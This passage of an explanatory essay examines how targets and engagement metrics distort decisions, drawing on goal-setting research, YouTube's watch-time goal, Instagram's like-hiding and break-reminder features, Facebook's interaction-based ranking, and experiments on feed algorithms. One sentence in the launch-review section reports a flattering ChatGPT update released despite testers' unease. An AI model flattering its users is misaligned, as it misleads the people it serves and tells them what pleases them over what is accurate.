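Carelessness doesn't explain the pattern, because careless people should understate their results as often as they overstate them, and students with goals overstated more. Most students were honest in every round. Those who lied mostly did so when they had nearly reached the goal, which is worrying for a team at 0.9 percent in the last week of June. Adding a monetary reward to the goal made no significant difference, so the temptation might remain even without bonuses. But the difference between the goal-only group and the do-your-best group is fragile, because it only just reached significance (p = 0.048) on a one-sided test. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that goals may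 do little harm where other people can see the work.

In *Goals Gone Wild*, Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) drew on many studies to argue that managers set too many goals. They compared goals to a strong medicine that needs a warning label. Their best-known case is the American retailer Sears, which set its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s. Staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Sears's chairman later admitted that the goals had "created an environment where mistakes did occur".

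Lying about word counts and selling needless repairs are closer to fraud than to drift. An experiment by Staw and Boettger, which Ordóñez and colleagues also describe, is more relevant. Students proofread a brochure paragraph that contained grammatical errors and glaring content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than those told to correct grammar or those told to correct content. The students with specific goals weren't cheating, but looking for the errors they had been asked to find. In another experiment, people given quantity and quality goals for choosing stocks sacrificed quality when both goals were hard.

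Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, whose research had done much to establish goal setting, replied angrily. Hundreds of experiments supported them, with specific, difficult goals improving performance. They accused their critics of relying on anecdotes and abandoning good scholarship. They wrote of the cheating experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" They also said they had been among the first to warn managers about the dangers of goals. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) answered in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* that the finding was atypical because most goal experiments gave people no chance to cheat.

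Locke and Latham are right that a list of disasters can't show how often targets cause harm, since many companies set hard targets without a scandal and people rarely write case studies about them. Their critics are right that an experiment that measures only the target can't reveal damage elsewhere. The two positions are less opposed than they sound, because goals can reliably improve what they specify and still hurt what they leave out, as the multitask model predicts. The critics also conceded that they couldn't yet say when managers should use goals and when they should avoid them.

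### YouTube's billion hours

*Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018), is an unusually detailed account of one target by people who pursued it. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Cristos Goodrow, who ran search and recommendations, describe how the company came to judge itself by watch time, the total time people spend watching videos.

YouTube had previously counted views, which recorded only that someone had started a video, so a misleading title could earn one as easily as a good video could. In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Many staff at Google, YouTube's owner, disagreed, since Google's search engine was meant to send people away quickly. The change would also reduce revenue at first, because ads ran only before videos and fewer starts meant fewer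 ads. Goodrow won after six months, and YouTube launched recommendations tuned for watch time in March 2012, accepting the short-term loss in a serious attempt to find a better proxy.

To persuade colleagues, Goodrow asked them to imagine a user who wants to learn to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it well in a minute. Another runs for ten minutes, is full of jokes, and may not teach it at all. Goodrow wanted to rank the longer one first. According to the chapter, "by definition, viewers are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video" than all of a one-minute video. This is surrogation because it equates watch time with happiness by definition, when YouTube could have asked viewers whether watching longer made them happier.

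In November 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, who ran the technical side of YouTube, announced a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the existing figure. The Information attributes the decision to the chief executive at the time, Salar Kamangar, and his lieutenants, and reports that they told employees the target mattered more than revenue. YouTube then divided the target into key results. The search and main app teams had to deliver a percentage increase, as did the team for television screens. Another key result was a number of hours for children's videos and gaming.

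Wojcicki kept the target when she took over, although she compared it to a religion and worried that it could do damage if badly managed. Goodrow's name appeared beside it at every weekly staff meeting, with a green, yellow or red bar. He had promised to resign if YouTube missed the deadline, and he checked the graph every day, even on holiday. His engineers looked for changes that added as little as 0.2 percent to watch time. In 2016 they found about 150, and needed nearly all of them. If each had added only 0.2 percent, the total gain would have been about 35 percent. YouTube reached a billion hours that October.

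The team says it made exceptions for users' benefit. For example, it stopped recommending tabloid-style videos such as "World's Worst Parents", whose preview image showed a baby in a pot on a stove. After three weeks, watch time had fallen by half a percent, more than two of the small wins had added. YouTube kept the change, and within three months watch time in the affected group had recovered and risen further. So leaders could overrule the metric, but the team measured every change's effect on watch time and built agreement inside the company before accepting a loss. A change that helped viewers but reduced watch time therefore needed a justification that wasn't required for a change that raised watch time at viewers' expense.

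Critics say far too few exceptions got through. In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that YouTube staff had warned executives about extreme and misleading videos, but that the executives, preoccupied with viewing time and other engagement figures, had failed to act. Bloomberg interviewed more than twenty current and former employees, according to Business Insider's *YouTube reportedly ignored employee warnings of 'bad virality'* (2019), and also described product changes that executives had shelved. A former engineer whose job had been to increase viewing time wrote in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube’s Feedback Loop* that the work had "unintended—but not unpredictable—consequences".

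These accounts are good evidence that staff saw a problem and raised it. They can't show how much of the problem the target caused, because some viewers would have looked for those videos anyway. YouTube had also started to address the problem before the press reports. Wojcicki and Goodrow say that the company began using surveys, likes and dislikes in 2015 to factor viewers' satisfaction into its recommendations. By 2019 it also had a metric called "quality watch time", though *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that the company was still deciding what "quality" meant.

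Viewer satisfaction is a better proxy than watch time, but it only measures how viewers feel. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw that the latest videos on Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had over thirty times as many likes as dislikes. Fans of extreme videos enjoy them, and the people those videos attack don't fill in the survey, so a company can satisfy its viewers while harming others.

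### Facebook's answer to the Senate

Companies often reply that they judge staff on much more than engagement. At a Senate hearing in April 2021, the technology critic Tristan Harris testified that Facebook relied on metrics such as the number of sessions and growth in weekly users. Senator Chris Coons then asked the company in writing which metrics it used to set goals for its product teams, particularly the News Feed team.

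In a reply dated almost two years after the hearing, Meta (2023), formerly Facebook, wrote that its process "is holistic and does not turn on any single goal or metric". Managers give each employee a rating, which determines pay. Product staff have goals for safety, security and objectionable content as well as engagement. Meta wrote that it would not consider a team successful if the team's changes increased both engagement and problematic content.

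Judging people on several goals is sensible, and the surrogation experiments support it, but a rating based on ten numbers can still depend mostly on one. The stock-picking experiment also suggests that people sacrifice quality goals first when every goal is hard. In its answer, Meta didn't list the metrics or their weights, or say whether Harris was right. Coons had also asked who decides when a top-line metric conflicts with a safety metric. Meta replied that safety was an important part of how it assessed its apps, but didn't say who decides.

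## Why do launch reviews approve what staff have warned about?

In a company that tests its changes, conflicts between a top-line metric and safety usually come up at the launch review. Suppose the photo app's notifications team brings its hidden off switch to a review. The team's slide shows daily users up 1 percent, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.3. The head of support thinks the change will annoy people, but can't say how many or how badly when a reviewer asks.

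Reviewers know what a 1 percent increase in daily users is worth because the company has a target for it, but they don't know how much to subtract for annoying users. Some of OpenAI's testers had a similarly hard-to-quantify concern in April 2025. They sensed that something was off about the flattering ChatGPT update, but the company released it anyway.

Reviewers have good reasons to discount a worry. Even experienced staff are poor at predicting what a change will do, as the many failed ideas at Microsoft show. Worries are also easy to raise. If five reviewers each independently object to one in five harmless changes, and a single objection can block a launch, the company will reject about two thirds of its harmless changes.

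But the company is partly responsible for the missing data about harm. The notifications team designed a test to measure daily users, and no test measured annoyance. A reviewer who demands data before taking the worry seriously is asking for something the company never collected.

Reviewers also have their own positions to think about. Suppose blocking a measured gain causes a reviewer 1 unit of trouble, because someone higher up will want to know why the number is lower than it could have been. Approving a harmful change causes 10 units, but only if somebody later traces the harm to that launch. If a reviewer thinks the change is 60 percent likely to hurt users, and sees a 5 percent chance that anyone would trace the harm, the expected trouble from approving it is 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3 units. Approval is safer for the reviewer even though the change will probably hurt people. Most reviewers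 care about more than their own trouble, and some would block the change, but doing so would cause them trouble each time.

### How separate checks can approve what most reviewers reject

A review can also approve a change that most of its members oppose without any pressure from above. This can happen when reviewers vote on separate checks instead of on the launch itself:

| Reviewer | Is the gain real? | Is the harm small? | Accepts both? |
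|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Designer | Yes | No | No |
| Engineer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each check passes by two votes to one, so the change launches even though only the analyst thinks it meets both conditions. Suppose there is also a third check, such as whether the change is legal. If each reviewer votes no on a different check, all three checks pass two to one, although no reviewer thinks the change should launch.

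This is the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had noticed the pattern in courts with several judges, and in 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that it extends beyond majority voting. They showed that no procedure can turn every combination of consistent individual judgments into complete and consistent group judgments if it treats all members alike and applies the same rule to every proposition.

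One fix is to vote on the launch itself. In the example, the group would then block the change even though majorities agree that the gain is real and that the harm is small. The notifications team would reasonably ask what the objection was. Companies that want to explain their decisions therefore have some reason to prefer checklists.

When reviewers decide by majority, voting on each check separately instead of on the whole launch can only make approval easier. Anyone who accepts the whole launch accepts every check, so a majority for the launch guarantees a majority on each check, but the reverse doesn't hold. If three reviewers each have an independent 70 percent chance of passing each check, a majority vote on the whole launch would reject about a fifth of the launches that pass two separate checks, and about three fifths of those that pass four.

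Those figures are probably too high for real reviews. Reviewers look at the same slides and tend to agree, and in many companies one executive decides after hearing the others. The dilemma explains how a group can overrule most of its members, but it isn't evidence that any particular company did so.

### Project Daisy

Companies can overrule a concern even when they have data to support it. In late 2019 Instagram tested Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts but not on users' own. *Case Study on Online Youth Harms*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, reconstructs the project from internal documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed. In earlier research, 37 percent of teenagers had cited fear of getting too few likes or comments as a reason for abandoning a post. The company also hoped the project would signal that it "cares about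 wellbeing".

Instagram gave the new version to 12 percent of its monthly users for six weeks:

| Measure | All users | Teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −1.0% (± 0.9) | not given |
| Ad clicks | −0.92% (± 0.30) | not given |
| Daily users | −0.09% (± 0.07) | +0.02% (± 0.16) |
| Time in the app | −0.29% (± 0.24) | −0.19% (± 0.49) |
| Likes | −1.16% (± 0.32) | −1.04% (± 0.40) |

The estimated loss was 1% of yearly revenue, with a range from 0.1% to 1.9%. Teenagers liked and commented less, but their daily use and time in the app didn't fall measurably.

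Instagram also surveyed about 2,700 younger users in each group. After seven weeks, those with hidden counts compared their likes with other people's less often (an average score of 2.44, versus 2.64 in the control group) and cared less about how many they got. They were more likely to think that hiding the counts made Instagram better for them and for others. One participant was glad that nobody else would notice when a post got few likes.

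There was also reasonable evidence against launching. Younger users felt about equally good while looking at their feed whether like counts were hidden (3.51) or visible (3.52). Older users felt slightly worse after three weeks with counts hidden, though most of that difference had disappeared by the seventh week. Both age groups found it harder to see which posts were popular, and some users missed the information. One participant would scroll past a meme unless it had about a hundred thousand likes. The discussion paper credits Daisy with positive effects on teenagers' well-being, but these scores offer little support for that. The Wall Street Journal's Jeff Horwitz, quoted on the Screenagers website, wrote that the test "didn't improve life for teens".

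Instagram's researchers tentatively recommended a launch but acknowledged that their findings didn't strongly support one, and called the case for it "a judgment call". They cited enthusiasm among policy makers, journalists and academics as a reason to launch. They advised dropping the Facebook version because likes were not a top concern for people there.

The Instagram launch planned for March 2020 didn't happen. A follow-up document considered either launching after more research and adjustments or blocking the launch because it failed to meet commercial metrics, including revenue targets. A later internal study found that Daisy reduced negative social comparison by 2 percent overall. Instagram released the feature in May 2021, 14 months late, as a setting that users had to turn on. It explained that hidden counts were "beneficial for some, and annoying to others".

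Letting people choose is sensible when users disagree, and Instagram had evidence that its users did. It was also the response that affected the company least, because most people never change a default. The documents can't show which reason mattered more.

Daisy's supporters had survey results with a control group, but no agreed way to weigh them against revenue. Reviewers can't compare a 0.2-point drop in how often teenagers compare likes with a loss of 1 percent of revenue unless someone has decided how much the drop is worth. If nobody has, they will find it easier to defend the revenue. Teenagers got the stronger version, with like counts hidden by default, only later, when Meta (2026) agreed to it as part of a settlement with US states.

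Some of these decisions probably never depended on a review. In the discussion paper, a former Facebook trust and safety analyst says that nothing with Daisy's implications for ad revenue would pass without approval from senior leaders, "namely Mark". The paper also cites CNN's coverage of court documents alleging that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a plan to disable beauty filters. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, and several other senior executives had backed it. Zuckerberg faced a similar choice in 2020 over how Facebook ranked reshared posts. A better review procedure wouldn't help much when one person with full authority hears the warning and decides against it.

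### The break reminder that hardly anyone used

Some safety features are meant to reduce use, so the more effective they are, the more they lower usage metrics. Instagram's "Take a Break", launched in December 2021, prompts people to stop scrolling after a set time. At first, users had to turn it on themselves.

In August 2026, George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental well-being team from April 2022 to February 2023, told a federal jury in Oakland, California, what happened next. The jury was hearing a case in which US states accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children. One of Volichenko's first tasks was to measure how many teenagers used the feature, and he found that about two in every 1,000 did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*).

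Volichenko's team argued for turning it on automatically for younger teenagers, and leadership refused. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026). The core metrics were how long and how often people used Meta's products. He said there was a lot of fear of large declines because several levels of leadership would have had to report the drop upward and explain it.

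The press accounts disagree about which feature leadership refused to turn on by default. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that it was Quiet Mode, a separate feature that silences notifications at night. In both accounts, the reason was that Volichenko expected turning the safety features on by default to have a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

A guardrail on time spent tends to let through safety features that have little effect. Suppose a break reminder cuts time in the app by 1 percent among the people who have it. If it is on for every teenager, their total time falls by 1 percent, and every dashboard shows the drop. If it is off by default and two in 1,000 turn it on, the total falls by 0.002 percent, which no ordinary test could detect. Reviewers who reject measurable losses will block the default-on version and approve the optional one, and the company can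 still truthfully announce a new safety feature.

Some witnesses thought this was more deliberate. Volichenko testified that he had heard his team existed mainly to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits. SBS reports that Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, called Take a Break "a feature that's designed to fail". Both were former employees critical of the company, and the states and Meta settled before the jury could weigh what they said.

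### Meta's answer

Mosseri gave the jury a different explanation. "Most teens didn't want it," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post, and Instagram decided to go ahead anyway. Gizmodo reports him saying that use started very low, so Instagram sent notifications encouraging teenagers to turn the reminder on. When those helped less than the company had hoped, he said, it made the reminder a default in Teen Accounts, the restricted accounts it introduced for teenagers in 2024. Mosseri also objected to judging Instagram by a single feature when it had launched many.

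The lawyers pressed Mosseri on a blog post from the feature's launch, in which he had written that more than 90 percent of teenagers who set the reminder kept it on. Internal documents put adoption at 1.8 percent. That is higher than Volichenko's figure, possibly because his team counted only teenagers who turned the tool on and then took the break. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram’s Take a Break feature helped less* that the 90 percent and 1.8 percent figures can both be true. Out of 1,000 teenagers, 18 would turn the reminder on and about 16 would keep it on. Mosseri replied that Instagram didn't yet know how few people would use a feature still under development, but he confirmed that Meta never went on to publish the low figure.

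The best part of Meta's defence is that it eventually adopted the default, which means its leaders accepted any resulting loss of engagement. They may have needed to try gentler methods first. But the states had sued in 2023, so legal pressure explains the timing at least as well.

Mosseri may also not have seen all the evidence. He said it was "news to me" that Instagram employees had limited his exposure to teen safety data (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If they did, the person best placed to accept a fall in Instagram's metrics knew less than his staff about the reasons to do so. NASA's top managers had a similar problem with the O-rings.

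Low use of the reminder doesn't establish that most teenagers didn't want it, because people also leave settings off when they don't know about them or can't find them. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, conceded that the company "knew adoption rates would be lower" if the tools weren't on by default. High use under a default wouldn't show that teenagers wanted the reminder either, because people also leave settings on without noticing them. Instagram could have turned the reminder on for a random half of teenagers, shown them a clear off switch, and asked a month later whether they were glad to have it. The answer might have supported Mosseri, and reviewers could have considered a measure of what teenagers wanted alongside the engagement figure.

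## What happened when Facebook ranked its feed by interactions?

In January 2018 Facebook tried to build its users' well-being into the metric that guided its News Feed. Zuckerberg announced that product managers, who had been trying to show people relevant posts, would now try to get them talking more with those close to them. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and predicted that time spent on Facebook would fall.

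Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017. People had been posting less about their own lives for years, and nothing Facebook tried had stopped it. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. They never worked out the cause of the decline, but suspected that professional videos were crowding out posts from friends. In a training video, one employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them, so well-being and business seemed to require the same change.

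### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook called the new metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and used a point system to calculate it:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. Responses that took more effort generally earned more points whether or not they were friendly, so before multipliers, ten furious comments counted as much as 300 likes.

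Tests in August 2018 showed that ranking by the metric was helping the business. People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. One memo also reported that posts from close connections were more trustworthy, and that users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users told data scientists they felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

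That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive posts were the ones going viral. A post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Even if only a tenth of the comments qualified as significant, that tenth counted as much as 48,000 likes in Facebook's ranking. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about self-care and animals spread poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

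Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was spreading angry posts further, because misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019 two researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 percent negative and blamed the new algorithm. Parties in Spain had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

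These witnesses had interests of their own. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13 percent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs attack posts may prefer to blame an algorithm for them. But publishers and parties in several countries gave the same account, and it matched what Facebook's staff saw in the data on reshares. If that account was right, the correlation r between the metric and harm was positive, at least for news and politics.

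### Scoring a post by what happens downstream

Staff eventually focused on a part of the formula called downstream MSI. It moved a post up someone's feed if the algorithm predicted that other people would comment on it or share it further along a chain of reshares.

Suppose Facebook must decide which of two posts to show first to a user called Ana. The probabilities here are invented, but the points are Facebook's:

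| | Friend's holiday photo | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Ana likes it (1 point) | 20% → 0.20 | 5% → 0.05 |
| Ana writes a significant comment (30 points) | 2% → 0.60 | 1% → 0.30 |
| Ana reshares it without text (5 points) | 0% → 0 | 2% → 0.10 |
| Score from Ana alone | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Downstream score | 0 | 1.20 |
| Total | 0.80 | 1.65 |

If Ana reshares the attack, 200 friends see it and two of them write significant comments, together worth 60 points. She has a 2 percent chance of resharing it, so the expected downstream score is 1.2 points. The attack now ranks first because of the argument it might start among her friends, even though Ana is much more likely to respond to the photo.

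Early tests showed that weakening downstream scoring for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. In April, Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other kinds of posts. She told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

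The fix applied only to civic and health posts, so it missed any that the software failed to recognize. An internal Facebook note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, acknowledges that the civic classifier missed a lot of content in many countries at risk of violence. It describes a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries that would remove downstream scoring of shares from everything one group of users saw. Staff would judge the result by inflammatory content and misinformation, but also by MSI and the number of sessions.

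Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for well-being, but two years later it would launch a fix for false and divisive content only if the fix didn't lower MSI much. Zuckerberg had heard the warning and could have acted on it, so keeping downstream scoring for most posts was deliberate from April 2020 at the latest.

Facebook partly reversed course in August 2021, when it announced it was gradually expanding tests that put less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. The tests were part of a wider effort to show less politics, which user surveys had prompted after critics blamed Facebook for helping to organize the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, said the drawbacks of relying on engagement for sensitive subjects had come to outweigh the benefits.

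### Facebook's reply

Backstrom also argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimization, which is why Facebook had a team to limit the damage. GoLocalProv's *Zuckerberg on Devastating Facebook Outage, Whistleblower Report, and More* reproduces a note to staff in which Zuckerberg defended the 2018 change. He wrote that Facebook had made the change knowing that people would spend less time on the site, which a company that put profit first wouldn't have done. He pointed out that polarization was flat or falling in many countries where people used social media just as heavily as Americans. He also argued, according to Fortune (2021), that such choices are mainly about balancing difficult social values, such as free expression against reducing harmful content.

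The August tests confirmed the loss of time. But the documents suggest that in 2017 Facebook was more worried about comments and posts, which the change was supposed to revive. Accepting that loss in 2018 also doesn't explain the refusal in 2020.

Zuckerberg's point about polarization is stronger. The documents are good evidence that publishers and parties felt pushed toward angrier content, but they don't show that readers became angrier. Showing that would require comparing people who see different feeds.

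### Why longer visits can mean less happy users

In a May 2018 presentation called "Is Ranking Good?", a Facebook employee answered "Probably." According to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, the employee wrote that usage dropped immediately wherever Facebook turned ranking off. The employee also worried that ranking removed the downside of bad friendships by hiding posts from people users had little in common with, and that this discouraged personal sharing.

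A drop in usage shows that people liked the ranked feed only if they use Facebook about as much as they would want to on reflection. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has just emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A kind host who judges only by the empty bowl will refill it either way.

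In their model, each user has a reflective side and an impulsive side, and what the reflective side wants counts as what the user wants. The user scrolls through items one at a time. An item is worth v on average to the reflective side, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the reflective side has a probability q of still being interested. Once it loses interest it gains nothing more, but it may not be able to leave, because each item has a probability p of catching the impulsive side, which moves straight on to the next one. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". Averaged over many visits,

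benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length of the visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit the user wants, and the second covers the part the user can't avoid. If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away.

Take v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so that the user wants ten items on average:

| Moreishness p | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
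|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 (a visit would give −4) |

An analyst who sees only the number of items would report steady progress until the user suddenly quit. The platform could also have reached 14 items by raising q with content that stays interesting for longer. The visits would be the same length, but the user's benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

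In this model, engagement can be a useful guide for a while if more moreish items are also more valuable, because visits and benefits can then grow together before they diverge. But whenever only moreishness changes, the feed that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit. The platform in the model wants to make its users happy and goes wrong only by treating use as a sign of enjoyment.

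The model optimistically assumes that users know what a visit will be worth on average and quit before they lose by it. People who misjudge this, or who have formed a habit, could end up worse off than if they had never joined. The model also can't show which real feeds are like chips and which are like salad, Kleinberg and colleagues' example of food that a host can safely refill.

### Asking people about each tweet

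Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied that question with 806 Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

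The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (by 0.17).

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one they were shown. Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. For politics, then, ranking that raised engagement also showed people tweets they wanted less, as in the bad cases of the model, while for other subjects it served users slightly better than the chronological feed.

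*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a larger gap among young adults. The feeds they put together themselves had less in common with an engagement-maximizing feed than randomly ordered feeds did. People may choose worthier posts when they arrange news for a researcher than they would read at home, which could explain part of that gap.

Another audit of Twitter is more favourable to the algorithm. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that ranking reduced the amount of news people saw and may have made the remaining news more politically moderate. Both audits can be right, because much of the political anger on Twitter comes from individuals rather than news organizations. Neither audit can show whether a feed's effects on people last after they stop reading.

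### Turning the algorithm off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*). Those users spent substantially less time on both apps. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But users' hostility toward the other party, views on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

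Two related experiments are closer to what Facebook's staff had worried about. One removed all reshared posts from people's feeds, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023). Participants saw less political news and fewer untrustworthy sources, but they became no less polarized. The other cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a further study from the collaboration, published in July 2026, which found that most users rarely saw untrustworthy sources and that removing them didn't measurably shift beliefs. The article's author, a misinformation researcher, fears that platforms will use the result to exonerate themselves.

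These results are serious evidence against the view that engagement ranking drives people apart, but they have weaknesses. Only 1.3 percent of the Facebook users who saw the invitation agreed to take part. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, also point out that Facebook made emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. These changes reduced misinformation in the control group, so the chronological feed was compared with an algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them much. Wagner called the studies rigorous but criticized Meta for setting the agenda.

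### Turning it on

People who have used a ranked feed for years may already have absorbed its effects, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested switching the feed on as well as off in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, chosen at random.

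People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events moved toward conservative positions by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 7.4 percentage points more likely to hold a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The views of people who switched from the ranked to the chronological feed didn't shift in the opposite direction, probably because the ranked feed had led new users to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed.

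This could explain why turning off Facebook's algorithm changed so little. But only about 1,200 participants had started on the chronological feed, and they had chosen it, so they may differ from other users in ways the survey missed. A change of opinion also isn't a harm in itself, and neither switch affected people's well-being or their hostility toward the other party. The tilt also predates X's current owner, Elon Musk. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million daily active accounts on a chronological feed. Ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of the seven countries studied.

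### Changing what the algorithm promotes

Other researchers kept the ranked feed and moved only certain posts. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. A language model flagged posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, which made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

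In one experiment on X, moving hostile political posts far down the feed made people feel 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale. In a second, adding such posts made people feel 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals come close to zero. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading but not in the survey afterwards, and time on X, reposts and likes did not change significantly. Hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones, although political posts as a whole got more than posts on other subjects. A feed that rewards engagement may therefore promote hostile posts mainly because it promotes politics.

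The largest test of this kind ran for six months around the 2024 election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, gave 9,386 people a browser extension that either left their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds unchanged or applied one of five new algorithms. Some promoted compassionate or reasoned posts, and another added news from credible outlets. Together, the new algorithms reduced polarization by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees.

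Engagement changed little. People spent about 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The extension covered only desktop computers, so total use could have changed differently. Still, the increase on X suggests that a company's engagement-based feed can be worse for society and still not maximize engagement.

Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, though, and their well-being didn't change. The worse experiences came mostly from the algorithm that added news and from one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes. The algorithm that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences.

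### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study changed. A chronological feed on Facebook removed uncivil posts but added untrustworthy ones, and the effects may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts directly and found an effect within a week. Gauthier and colleagues compared whole feeds, as the Meta experiments did, and so also found no effect on hostility between parties. The studies also measured different things. Milli and colleagues found that a tweet can make someone think worse of their opponents for a minute, but this need not change how that person answers a survey three months later.

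The experiments found at most small effects on polarization, so they don't support the claim that feed ranking is a main cause of political hatred in the United States. They better support the narrower claim that ranking by engagement shows people angrier political posts than they say they want.

None of the field experiments could test the complaint from Poland. If a party posts more attacks because the algorithm rewards them, the treatment and control groups both use a platform with more attacks on it, so comparing the groups won't reveal the change. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have larger effects because publishers and politicians would adapt to it. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) comes closer, with a controlled experiment on how rankings and audiences influence each other over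 time. Rewarding engagement and personalizing the ranking together increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content. But the experiment studied readers, so it doesn't show whether parties change what they post.

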